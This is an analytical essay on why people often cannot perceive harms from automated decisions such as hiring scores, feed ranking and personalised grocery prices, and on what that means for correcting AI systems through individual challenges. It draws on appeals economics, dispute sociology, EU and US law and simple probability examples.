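# Harms people cannot perceive, and what they mean for correcting AI systems through individual challenges

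## How individual challenges are supposed to correct an AI system

Organisations use AI systems to decide, or to help staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Some mistakes these systems make concern a single person, such as a wrong figure in a credit file. Others come from the system's design and repeat across thousands of people. One way to find and repair both kinds is to let the people affected object. Each objection makes someone look at a decision again, and a run of similar objections can show the operator that the system itself needs changing. But people have to notice a harm before they can object to it, so an unperceived harm, meaning one that the sufferer does not know of or does not recognise as a harm, produces no objection.

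Contestation means challenging a decision about oneself and asking someone to review or change it. A man whose bank refuses him a mortgage contests the refusal when he writes back that the bank has counted a debt he repaid last year. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) treats contestation as broader than "recourse", computer scientists' term for a person's ability to get a different answer from a model by changing the inputs. Advice to pay down a debt and apply again offers recourse, but it assumes the refusal was right and gives the applicant no way to dispute it. The paper's analysis of 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics found little agreement on what contestability is, but did find agreement that its purpose is to protect individuals. Correcting the system is a more demanding aim, because the operator has to read the challenges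 together and trace them to a common cause.

That cause is often the system's objective, which is what its builders make it predict or maximise. A video site's recommender, for example, might maximise minutes watched. Builders often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. An insurer looking for its sickest members might rank them by past spending on their care. An objective is misspecified when it differs from what the builders meant the system to achieve, so a system can do well on it and still do harm. If some very ill members have cost the insurer little because they live far from a hospital, the system can predict spending perfectly and still put them at the bottom of the list.

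In US discrimination law, a rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group more than another. For example, a minimum height for warehouse staff excludes more women than men. US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in hiring. It flags a selection step when one group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a test, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the rule flags the test.

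### Why appeals might find errors cheaply

The economics of courts has a well-developed theory of how losers' complaints can correct a decision-maker. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) explains why a legal system should let losing parties appeal when it could spend the money on better trials. Losing parties have information about whether the court erred. If they use it in deciding whether to appeal, the higher court hears only a subset of cases, in which errors are more common than in the rest. Better trials cost more in every case, including those the court would have decided correctly anyway. The same reasoning explains why the loser starts the appeal, since a higher court choosing its own cases would not know which ones were likely to contain errors.

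Shavell later illustrated the waste this avoids with an example in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). Suppose an appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. Appealing a case with a 15% chance of reversal then has an expected benefit of $37,500, well below its cost. Most cases reviewed at random would have a similar or lower chance of reversal.

What makes the right people come forward? Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the condition in its simplest form. Let Rc be the return a losing party can expect from an appeal if the trial court erred, Rn the return if it did not, and c the private cost of appealing. The higher court is more likely to reverse a real error than a correct decision, so Rc is larger than Rn. Then if

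Rc > c > Rn

a party appeals if and only if the trial court erred. Take invented figures of $5,000 for Rc, $500 for Rn and $1,000 for c. A wronged party gains by appealing, and a party who lost fairly would spend $1,000 to gain $500 and stays at home. Should appeals cost only $200, everyone would bring one, but a filing fee of $1,000 restores the gap. Should they cost $6,000, nobody would, and a subsidy of $2,000 repairs that. In principle the state can always find a fee or subsidy that separates the two groups.

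All this depends on the losing party knowing which group they are in. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014) build on the model in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* and explicitly assume that litigants know whether the trial court made a mistake. Shavell's article also considers litigants with imperfect information, so he did not think they needed complete knowledge. But they need some, as a small extension of his inequality shows. Suppose the court has wronged one party in a hundred and nobody can tell whether they are that one. Each party then expects an appeal to return 0.01 × $5,000 + 0.99 × $500 = $545. That is less than the $1,000 cost, so nobody appeals. A subsidy of $500 would lead all hundred to appeal, because fees and subsidies can only separate people who already expect different returns. If everyone expects the same return, the reviewer has to check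 every decision, and the saving that justified appeals disappears.

The assumption is fairly safe for courts. A losing party knows there was a trial, has usually heard the other side's evidence, and has received the judgment. A person harmed by an automated decision may have none of this information.

*A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (Schwartz, 1995) raises different objections to Shavell's model. It objects that the model lets losing parties choose whether to appeal but treats the supply of cases at trial as fixed, which makes trials look harder to improve than they are and so overstates the value of appeals. Its more serious objection is that Shavell's judges draw no inference from the fact that a party has appealed. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge who reasoned about this would infer from the appeal itself that the trial court had erred, and would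 reverse every time. But then every losing party would appeal, and the decision to appeal would no longer distinguish wrong rulings from correct ones.

Shavell answered that procedural rules should keep judges from taking an appeal itself as evidence of error, and that in practice judges don't do so. The civil procedure teachers he asked agreed that citing the appeal as a reason for judgment would be unseemly and perhaps grounds for reversal. Schwartz had anticipated some of this and objected that a rational judge has no reason to follow such a rule once an appeal has been filed. Shavell's answer seems adequate as a description of real courts, and Chopard and colleagues adopt it. It also applies to companies, since an operator that granted every challenge without reviewing it would soon get challenges from everybody. But neither Shavell's argument nor Schwartz's helps when the loser doesn't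 know that anything went wrong.

Real appeals separate wrong judgments from right ones only roughly. According to Shavell (2010), about three-quarters of US appeals fail. This is compatible with the theory, because a pool of cases in which one in four deserves reversal may still have a much higher error rate than judgments in general. But reviewers have to expect many unfounded challenges among the good ones.

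The possibility of an appeal can also affect decisions before anyone brings one. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006), the threat of reversal leads judges to make better first decisions. Chopard and colleagues show that the opposite can also happen, because a judge who cares more about the final outcome than about reputation may take less care, knowing that the appeals court will catch mistakes. An operator of an AI system could respond in either way, but both responses depend on the operator expecting challenges. It has little reason to expect any if the people it harms do not notice the harm.

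### Naming, blaming and claiming

Sociologists of law have studied how a person gets from an injury to a complaint, which Shavell's basic model takes as given. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide this path into three steps. Their main example is a population living downwind from a nuclear test site, where radiation has given some people cancer and only some of them know they are sick.

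Naming is the step in which a person comes to see an experience as an injury. For the cancer victims, it means learning that they are ill. It can also mean seeing a familiar condition differently. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became the basis of a claim for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. The next step is blaming, in which the person holds someone else responsible and believes that something might be done. The shipyard worker blames his employer, or the firm that made the insulation. People who blame themselves are less likely to reach this step, or even to see the experience as an injury. The last step is claiming, in which the person tells whoever they hold responsible about the injury and asks for a remedy. If the other side refuses any part of the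 request, there is a dispute.

Felstiner and colleagues hold that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes. Most drop out early, because people don't perceive the injury, don't turn it into a grievance, or complain to friends instead of to the party responsible. They suggest that perceiving the injury, which they call naming, may be the critical step, and that the amount of disputing in a society may depend more on what people first perceive as an injury than on anything they decide later.

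The view that most injuries drop out early is plausible and widely applicable, but the evidence doesn't support a general percentage. Felstiner and colleagues offer a framework rather than a measurement, and they base the claim about early losses on a few earlier studies. They also explain why the first step is hard to measure. To count people with an injury they haven't noticed, a researcher must distinguish people who are sick without knowing it from people who are healthy, and asking shipyard workers about their symptoms changes what the workers believe about their health. The researcher must also decide whose definition of injury to use, which becomes contentious when a harm feels like good service.

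The losses are not evenly spread either. Felstiner and colleagues expect class, education and social networks to influence who gets through the early steps. They therefore suspect that reforms to the later steps, such as small claims courts and waived court fees, mainly help people who have already recognised their problem, and may even widen the inequality. Psyche's essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* argues similarly that individual appeals against algorithmic grading would probably let a disproportionate number of wealthier students raise their grades, and would leave in place those students' existing advantage among the high marks. An operator who relies on complaints to correct a system will therefore fit it to the people who complain.

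### The steps as a product

Naming, blaming and claiming happen in sequence, so their effects multiply:

expected challenges = people harmed × chance of noticing × chance of blaming the system × chance of claiming

Each chance applies only to the people who got through the step before. For instance, the chance of blaming is the share of people who attribute the harm to the system, among those who noticed it. Felstiner and colleagues describe a hypothetical group in which 30% develop cancer and 10% of the whole group know they are sick, so the chance of noticing is one in three.

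As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI system harms 10,000 people. If half of them notice the harm, 40% of those blame the system, and 10% of those make a claim, the operator can expect 200 challenges. If only one harmed person in a thousand notices and the other percentages stay the same, the operator can expect 0.4. The table also shows the probability that the operator receives no valid challenges, assuming each person acts independently.

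| Chance of noticing | Chance of blaming | Chance of claiming | Expected challenges | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 200 | practically zero |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 10 | under 0.01% |

Doubling the claim rate, perhaps through a simpler form or free legal help, raises the expected number of challenges from 0.4 to 0.8, which still leaves a 45% chance that the operator receives none. Even in the last row, where everyone who notices the harm blames the system and claims, the total is only 10, because the number of challenges can't exceed the number of people who notice. Of the three chances in the second row, noticing also has the most room to rise. It could increase a thousandfold, compared with at most tenfold for claiming and two and a half times for blaming.

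Assuming that people bring challenges independently favours the pessimistic conclusion, because one successful claim can make others in the same position more likely to bring their own. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman said she had won damages after police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. Challenges may therefore arrive in bursts, but a burst needs a first challenge, and when the expected number is 0.4 there is usually none.

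Unfounded challenges make it even harder for the operator to judge the system. Suppose the same system decides about a million people and treats 990,000 of them correctly, but one in 5,000 of those complains anyway, which adds 198 challenges. If the probability of noticing is 0.5, the operator sees about 400 challenges and roughly half are justified, which should cause alarm. If it is 0.001, the operator sees about 198 challenges and finds almost all of them groundless, so even a conscientious manager could conclude that the system works well.

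Records of actual disputes also leave out people who never bring a challenge. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and sorted them by the challenger's main obstacle. Stewart treats contestation as a sequence in which the person needs to know the reason for the decision, then needs evidence to test it, a forum, standards by which the forum decides, and a remedy. A failure at any point blocks the rest. Among resolved cases, challengers who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases get litigated, and a single researcher did all the coding, so the gap can't be read as the effect of giving people evidence. Not knowing the reason for the decision was the main obstacle in only 7% of the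 cases. Stewart attributes this to observability, since people stuck at that point may never go to court. Court cases are therefore a very poor measure of how many people drop out earlier.

### Rights to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for giving individuals in the United States a right to contest AI decisions. Proposals for regulating AI there had concentrated on rules for whole systems, such as audits and assessments before deployment, and Kaminski and Urban propose the individual right in addition to such rules. They argue that it fits a long tradition of due process, the principle that a person facing a serious decision is entitled to fair procedures, including a chance to challenge it. They also compare ways of designing the right. It can consist of precise rules or broad standards, and it can prescribe only a procedure or also give the challenger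 substantive rights to a certain result. Combining these two distinctions gives four models, which they illustrate with existing schemes such as the US process for disputing credit card charges.

A right of this kind mostly raises one factor in the product, the chance of claiming. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users in which 230 had appealed against a platform's removal of content or a similar measure. Many of them had trouble finding out how to appeal or getting any answer. They had noticed the measure and knew whom to blame, so a better procedure would have helped them directly. It would do much less for people who had noticed nothing. Kaminski and Urban accept that a challenge is not meaningful without notice and transparency, but duties to notify people that a decision exists are a separate subject.

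European Union law already includes a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions, which apply when the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. In the cases of consent and contract, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to provide at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance suggests that the organisation must review its decision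 internally, but does not specify how. Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, reads the provision as also having concrete implications for transparency, which is sensible because people cannot contest a decision they do not know about.

The European Commission proposed changes to the article in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, which critics saw as weakening it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the changes to the article. The member states agreed their position on the data protection changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

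### What a person has to be able to see

A right to contest, however well designed, starts from a person who thinks there is something to contest. For an automated decision, that person has to be able to see four things:

1. that someone or something made a decision about them;
2. that they did worse than a comparator, meaning another person, a group or an alternative outcome against which they could tell;
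3. that the system caused the difference;
4. that the result is bad for them.

To name a harm, a person has to see the decision, the comparator and the bad result, and to blame someone for it, she also has to see the cause. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may see all four. She has a letter that mentions an automated credit score, her sister with the same income and debts got a loan from the same bank, and she needed the money. But suppose the bank's system approves her loan at 9% interest when it would offer 7% to a customer with the same finances. She knows the bank made a decision, but it looks good to her because she got the loan. She doesn't know that the other customer would get a lower rate, so she pays the extra interest every month and never thinks to write to the bank.

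## Decisions people do not know were made

The borrower paying 9% at least knows that her bank made a decision about her. Many automated decisions give the person affected no sign that they happened. For example, a search engine lists one plumber below thirty others, an employer's software gives a CV so low a score that no recruiter opens it, or a delivery app shows one customer a higher price for milk.

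Companies sometimes hide these decisions on purpose, but often they have no reason to announce them. A ranking of two thousand CVs contains two thousand small decisions, and the employer only cares about the top twenty.

### Ranking without removal

A ranking system can hide an item without removing it. Few people scroll far, so ranking an item low enough works much like deleting it. Someone who writes a post still sees it on their own page, and their friends see a feed full of other things, so neither the writer nor the friends notice that the post is missing from the feed.

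For *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Eslami, Rickman, Vaccaro and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom did not know that software chose which of their friends' posts they saw. The researchers then showed each participant all their friends' posts alongside the ones Facebook had displayed. Many were surprised and some were angry, most of all about missing posts from family and close friends. Some had already noticed that a friend seemed to have gone quiet, and had assumed that the friend was leaving them out. They blamed the friend for what the software had done, so they would have taken any complaint to the friend.

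The sample was small and the finding is more than ten years old. Far more people now know that software filters their feeds, so the figure of 25 out of 40 is out of date. But knowing this doesn't tell them which posts the filter left out. The study is also better evidence of hidden decisions than of hidden harm. By the end, most participants were content with Facebook's choices, and two to six months later most were about as satisfied with the site as they had been before they knew.

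### Scores that applicants never see

Job applicants often learn that an employer has turned them down, but they rarely learn of a score behind the rejection. In January 2026 two applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software screens candidates for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), describes a system that scores applicants from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, by their predicted likelihood of success. They allege that the system draws on social media profiles, location data and other material that applicants never submitted, and that employers typically review only the high scorers and often discard the others before a person looks at them.

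Bhaumik applied to Microsoft for a job managing responsible-AI programmes and two days later received an automated rejection that didn't include a score. Kistler applied to PayPal through a link containing the words "eightfold.ai", but few applicants would infer anything from a web address.

The lawsuit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law that requires companies selling reports about people to let those people see and correct them. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the suit does not directly accuse Eightfold of discrimination. That would have been hard to argue, since neither woman had seen her score. Under the Act, an employer who means to reject an applicant because of such a report must first give her a copy. If Eightfold's scores count as consumer reports, applicants must be told about them. The complaint quotes the Senate report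 on the original bill, which noted that people who don't know they lost a job because of a credit report have no chance to tell their side.

Eightfold disputes the description. It says that it uses information applicants choose to submit and data its customers authorise, and that candidates can view and correct errors (HR Brew, 2026). In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a July brief, it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The plaintiffs also cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025, according to FindLaw. On 1 October 2026 Mills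 still described the central question as open.

A ruling for Eightfold would settle what one statute covers, but applicants could know no more about their scores than before. Even if applicants have a right to view and correct their data, they have to ask to use it. HRExaminer's *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't* makes this objection to similar rights under California's privacy law, which mostly require consumers to ask even though they cannot know whether asking is worthwhile.

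### One customer's price

When an online store personalizes its prices, a shopper sees what she is charged for milk, but it looks like the price everyone pays. She would have to see another shopper's screen to find out that the store had set the price for her.

Three US organisations ran this comparison on the grocery app Instacart: the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the media group More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how 437 volunteers in four cities added the same items from the same store to their carts at the same time and stopped before paying. Gardner and Gedye (2026), who presented the method under the same title, list five experiments in September 2025 and describe comparing the prices in volunteers' screenshots.

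Instacart's app showed 74% of the items at more than one price. An item could have up to five prices, and basket totals varied by 7% on average, according to ConsumerAffairs. The Packer's *Instacart Ends AI-driven Price Experiments After Criticism* reports that some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did.

The volunteers were members and followers of the organisations, so they don't represent all shoppers, but this hardly matters for the main finding, because two shoppers' screens are enough to prove that a price differs. The 74% figure is less certain because it depends on which stores and products the investigators chose. They also estimated that such pricing could cost a typical family up to $1,200 a year. At a 7% price difference, a family would pay that much extra only if it spent about $17,000 a year on groceries and always got the higher price. But Instacart's pricing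 tool let retailers run random tests, according to The Packer, so most families would presumably have got some of the lower prices too. Because the tests were random, the experiment is also no evidence that Instacart charged people more because of who they were.

Instacart had earlier stated on its website that shoppers were not aware of its pricing experiments, which Fortune (2025) says were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. On 22 December 2025, the company said it was ending them. It had also agreed to a $60 million settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which Chain Store Age describes as unrelated. The change in pricing followed a coordinated test by hundreds of people. An ordinary customer who suspected nothing could not have prompted that change, and even one who was suspicious would have had only her own receipt as evidence.

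### Filters before the last visible step

People who do receive a rejection may still misread it, because most of the harm often happens at an earlier step than the one that sends the message. A company might use software to choose who sees its job advert, then to sort the CVs and mark an online test, before a manager interviews those who remain. A candidate who fails the interview will go over the answers she gave there and has no reason to think about the advert.

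Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports on a case about early filters of this kind. Workday sells personnel software to other companies, and Derek Mobley alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants. In June 2026 the judge let most of the claims go ahead, according to Mills. Mobley had applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday, and one rejection reached him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The time of the email suggested that no human had read his application, a clue he would not have had if the software had sent it at nine o'clock.

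Early filters can also defeat a check that looks at one step at a time. Suppose a company hires in four stages, and each stage passes 90% of the applicants from group A who reach it and 80% of those from group B. At every stage the ratio is 80/90, or 0.89, which is well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule demands. But an applicant has to pass all four:

Group A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

Group B: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

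The ratio for the whole pipeline, the chain of steps that together produce one outcome, is 0.62.

| Stages completed | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 81% | 64% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 66% | 41% | 0.62 |

Two stages are enough to bring the pipeline's ratio below four fifths. If each of k stages has the same ratio r, the pipeline's ratio is r to the power k, so small gaps compound.

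Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the company rejects about 344 from group A and 590 from group B, a difference of nearly 250. Of these extra rejections, 100 happen at the first stage and only about 30 at the interview, which is the last stage. If applicants can see only the interview, they see about an eighth of the difference.

Real pipelines may behave differently. If the first filter is unfairly strict with group B, the group B candidates who pass it may be stronger than those from group A, and the gap at later stages could shrink or reverse. An employer can also find the 0.62 by calculating the ratio for the whole process, which the US guidelines containing the four-fifths rule tell employers to do first. But one company may deliver the advert, a second may rank the CVs and a third may run the test, and each can truthfully report 0.89. New York City's law on automated hiring tools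 calls for a bias audit of each tool, which produces a ratio for that tool alone. People who never saw the advert never applied, so nobody records them as rejected.

### What court cases can show about hidden decisions

Lawsuits can't show how often people are in this position. In 7% of the court cases that Stewart collected, the main obstacle was not knowing the reason for a decision, but the people in those cases knew that there was a decision. Stewart also included a case only if the affected people or their representatives had tried to challenge the decision, which rules out everyone who never heard of it. The 7% therefore can't be used even as a low estimate of how often decisions stay hidden.

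Stewart also describes how cases drop out before they reach court. Lawyers turn down claims they cannot prove, and people without obvious evidence may not recognise that they have a claim. Confidential arbitrations and informal settlements with regulators do not reach court either.

Stewart, who did all the coding, recoded 50 of the cases two weeks later and coded the outcome the same way in 48 of them. This shows that Stewart coded consistently, but a second person could still have classified cases differently, especially when deciding between lacking a reason and lacking evidence, a boundary Stewart calls porous.

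### Duties to tell people

The obvious remedy for a hidden decision is to tell the person about it, and several laws now require this to some extent.

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people that it uses automated decision-making of the kind Article 22 covers, and to give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union widened the range of decisions covered by holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. That case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, so she knew about the refusal before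 she asked for an explanation.

The timing of these duties limits their usefulness. The organisation usually has to give general information when it collects the data, typically in a privacy policy, and further information when someone requests it. No article requires it to notify a person when its software ranks her at the bottom of a list.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to this. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk AI systems make, or help make, decisions about them. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, postpones the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article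 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so the right to an explanation will probably have little effect before then either.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation only if a decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She therefore has to suspect the harm before she can ask. The list of high-risk systems also leaves out most systems that rank posts or price groceries.

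The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, addresses silent demotion on online platforms. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts the visibility of a user's content must give that user a specific statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam applied the article to the social network X, which had restricted the account of a Dutch researcher, Danny Mekić, without properly explaining why. But the duty covers only restrictions that a platform imposes because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. If a recommender ranks a post 400th because it predicts few clicks, the platform does not have to give the author a statement. That is probably unavoidable, since a feed ranks posts millions of times an hour, but it means that the most common form of demotion stays invisible to authors.

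New York City's experience suggests that a legal duty to notify people can also produce very few notices. Since July 2023, employers there have had to tell candidates ten business days before using an automated hiring tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and the required notices from 13. Some of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, but an outsider cannot tell. According to Mills, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025, and the city has since begun to investigate on its own initiative and issue fines. Colorado has replaced its original AI law with one that imposes narrower notice duties from January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026).

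### Suing over a decision one cannot prove

Notifying people is hardest when surveillance is secret, because telling a suspect that the police are listening would defeat the purpose. Courts have therefore had to decide whether people can challenge a surveillance measure without showing that it was used on them. European and American courts have reached very different answers.

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open mail and listen to telephone calls, in some cases without ever informing the person. They had no evidence that they had been under surveillance, and the government said they had not been. The European Court of Human Rights still accepted them as potential victims, calling it unacceptable for people to lose a right under the European Convention on Human Rights simply because the state kept them unaware of the violation.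 The lawyers lost because the court considered the German safeguards adequate.

*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) turned this into a test. Zakharov, an editor in St Petersburg, objected to rules requiring mobile operators to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. The court asked whether the law could affect him and whether Russia offered an effective remedy. The law could affect him because it covered every mobile phone user. If a country has an effective remedy, the applicant must also show that his situation puts him at risk. Otherwise, he does not need to. Zakharov won without proving that anyone had intercepted his calls.

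US federal courts require plaintiffs to have standing, which means a concrete injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, human rights groups and media organisations challenged a law allowing surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they were often in contact with such people. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they lacked standing, because an injury had to be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on a chain of guesses about what the government would do. Some had travelled abroad to avoid using the telephone, and the court treated this expense as self-inflicted. A few months later Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance, including an order to the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so the leaked order gave it evidence that the programme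 included its calls, and in 2015 an appeals court allowed its challenge to that programme.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) extended the requirement to data held by private companies. TransUnion, a credit agency, had marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, after comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court, again by five to four, let 1,853 of them claim damages for the false alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. It did not let the other 6,332 do so, because they had the same alert in their files but no proof that anyone outside the company had seen it. The majority noted that no evidence showed these people knew about the alerts, and could not see how a risk they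 were unaware of had injured them. Their ignorance weighed against their claims, even though ignorance of this kind had been the reason for hearing *Klass*.

The American rule has a serious argument behind it, since courts that hear anyone who might be affected by a programme end up supervising policy in the abstract, without the facts a real injury provides. But the rule works badly when the operator controls whether anyone can learn those facts. The European approach avoids this problem by letting a court examine the system before any individual has noticed anything. It concerns human rights violations by states, though, and doesn't give a job applicant a similar claim against a software company.

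Some American plaintiffs may do better in state courts, which set their own rules on standing. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, August 2026) reports that California's appeal courts disagree on whether people suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in state court need a concrete injury. Kistler and Bhaumik filed their case in a California court, but it now has a federal docket number (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). If they can show that Eightfold passed reports about them to employers, they resemble the 1,853 class members in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* who had standing because their reports went to third parties, more than the 6,332 whose reports did not.

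### What a notice leaves out

Even if every disclosure law worked perfectly and an applicant learned that software had ranked her 212th out of 900, she wouldn't know whether a sound system would have ranked her 40th or 600th.

This leaves her in the same position as the hundred litigants in the earlier example, none of whom appealed because nobody could tell which one the court had wronged. Sending all hundred the same notice would not change that, because a notice can help the right people come forward only if something in it differs between good decisions and bad ones.

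An explanation doesn't necessarily supply the difference. Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She cannot check the calculation, compare herself with similar people or see what score another input would have produced. In four of the resolved cases, the organisation had given a detailed explanation but the challenger obtained no evidence about the system, and all four challengers lost. Four cases prove little, but a test from July 2026 illustrates the problem. For Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, investigators submitted CVs to two AI recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. An applicant who submits her CV once sees at most one score, and even an honest explanation of that score would not tell her that a second attempt might have produced a higher one.

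Stewart proposes giving people a right to test the system themselves by changing details of their application and seeing whether the result changes. In one invented case, a hiring screen rejects a 58-year-old. When she enters a later graduation year, her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71. This would help with the problem that a bare notice leaves. But the right begins with an adverse decision and gives her 30 days to request access, so she must already know about the decision and suspect it enough to spend an evening on the test.

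Many people need help to contest a decision. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed people seeking land and housing near Chennai and affordable housing around Boston, and the lawyers, charity workers and officials who dealt with them. They concluded that people need clear information about a decision to contest it, but that information is not sufficient, and much depends on intermediaries who stay with a case. Neither place used algorithms, so the finding concerns public services generally. Automation seems unlikely to make the intermediaries less necessary.

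Notices can still be useful when recipients compare how they were treated. If two neighbours know that a shopping app varies its prices, they can check whether it charges them the same. Since November 2025, a New York state law has required shops that use customers' data to set individual prices to say so next to the price. A customer who reads this label learns that an algorithm made a decision about her, but not whether her neighbour is paying less.

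## Disparities that show only across many cases

If the customer asks the man next door and learns that he pays less for the same milk, she can't tell from two receipts whether the shop is charging women more than men or its software is trying out prices at random. Automated decisions about jobs, loans and medical care often leave people in this position. They know their own outcome, but the evidence of harm is a pattern across thousands of decisions.

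### What one rejection tells an applicant

Suppose a fair hiring system accepts 10% of all applicants. A biased one accepts 10% of group A but only 6% of group B. That is a large disparity, since the ratio of 0.6 falls far below four fifths. A woman from group B applies and receives a rejection. The biased system rejects 94% of group B and the fair one 90%, so her rejection is only slightly more probable if the system is biased:

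0.94 / 0.90 = 1.04

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the amount by which this ratio should raise her suspicion. If she began with a 10% suspicion of bias, or odds of 1 to 9, the rejection multiplies those odds by 1.04 and raises her suspicion to 10.4%. Out of 1,000 group B applicants, the biased system rejects 940, while a fair one would have rejected 900. The additional 40 were rejected because of the bias, but they received the same letter as the other 900.

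Further rejections add to her suspicion slowly, even if each decision is independent of the others.

| Rejections in a row | Suspicion of bias | Chance of this run if the system is fair | Chance of this run if it is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 90% | 94% |
| 5 | 12% | 59% | 73% |
| 20 | 21% | 12% | 29% |
| 51 | just over 50% | 0.5% | 4% |

A group B applicant would need 51 rejections in a row before bias became more likely than not, and even the biased system would accept 96% of group B applicants at least once in 51 attempts. An acceptance is evidence against bias, because the biased system accepts group B applicants only 0.6 times as often as the fair one, and it offsets about twelve rejections. Counting both acceptances and rejections, a group B applicant facing the biased system would need about 215 applications, on average, to reach even odds that the system is biased.

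A real applicant learns less than this. If twenty employers use the same screening software and it gives her CV the same low mark each time, she learns little more from twenty rejections than from one. She would also expect a run of rejections if her CV were weak, and most people will consider that explanation first.

### What pooled records tell an operator

Someone who holds the records of 1,000 applicants from each group can see the bias easily. The biased system has accepted 100 people from group A and 60 from group B, a difference of 0.04 in the acceptance rate. If both groups really had the same chance, it would be about 8%, and luck alone would typically make the two rates differ by about

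√(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) = 0.012

The actual difference is 3.3 times the standard error (z = 3.3). A fair system would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in a thousand tries. About 720 applicants per group would give the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

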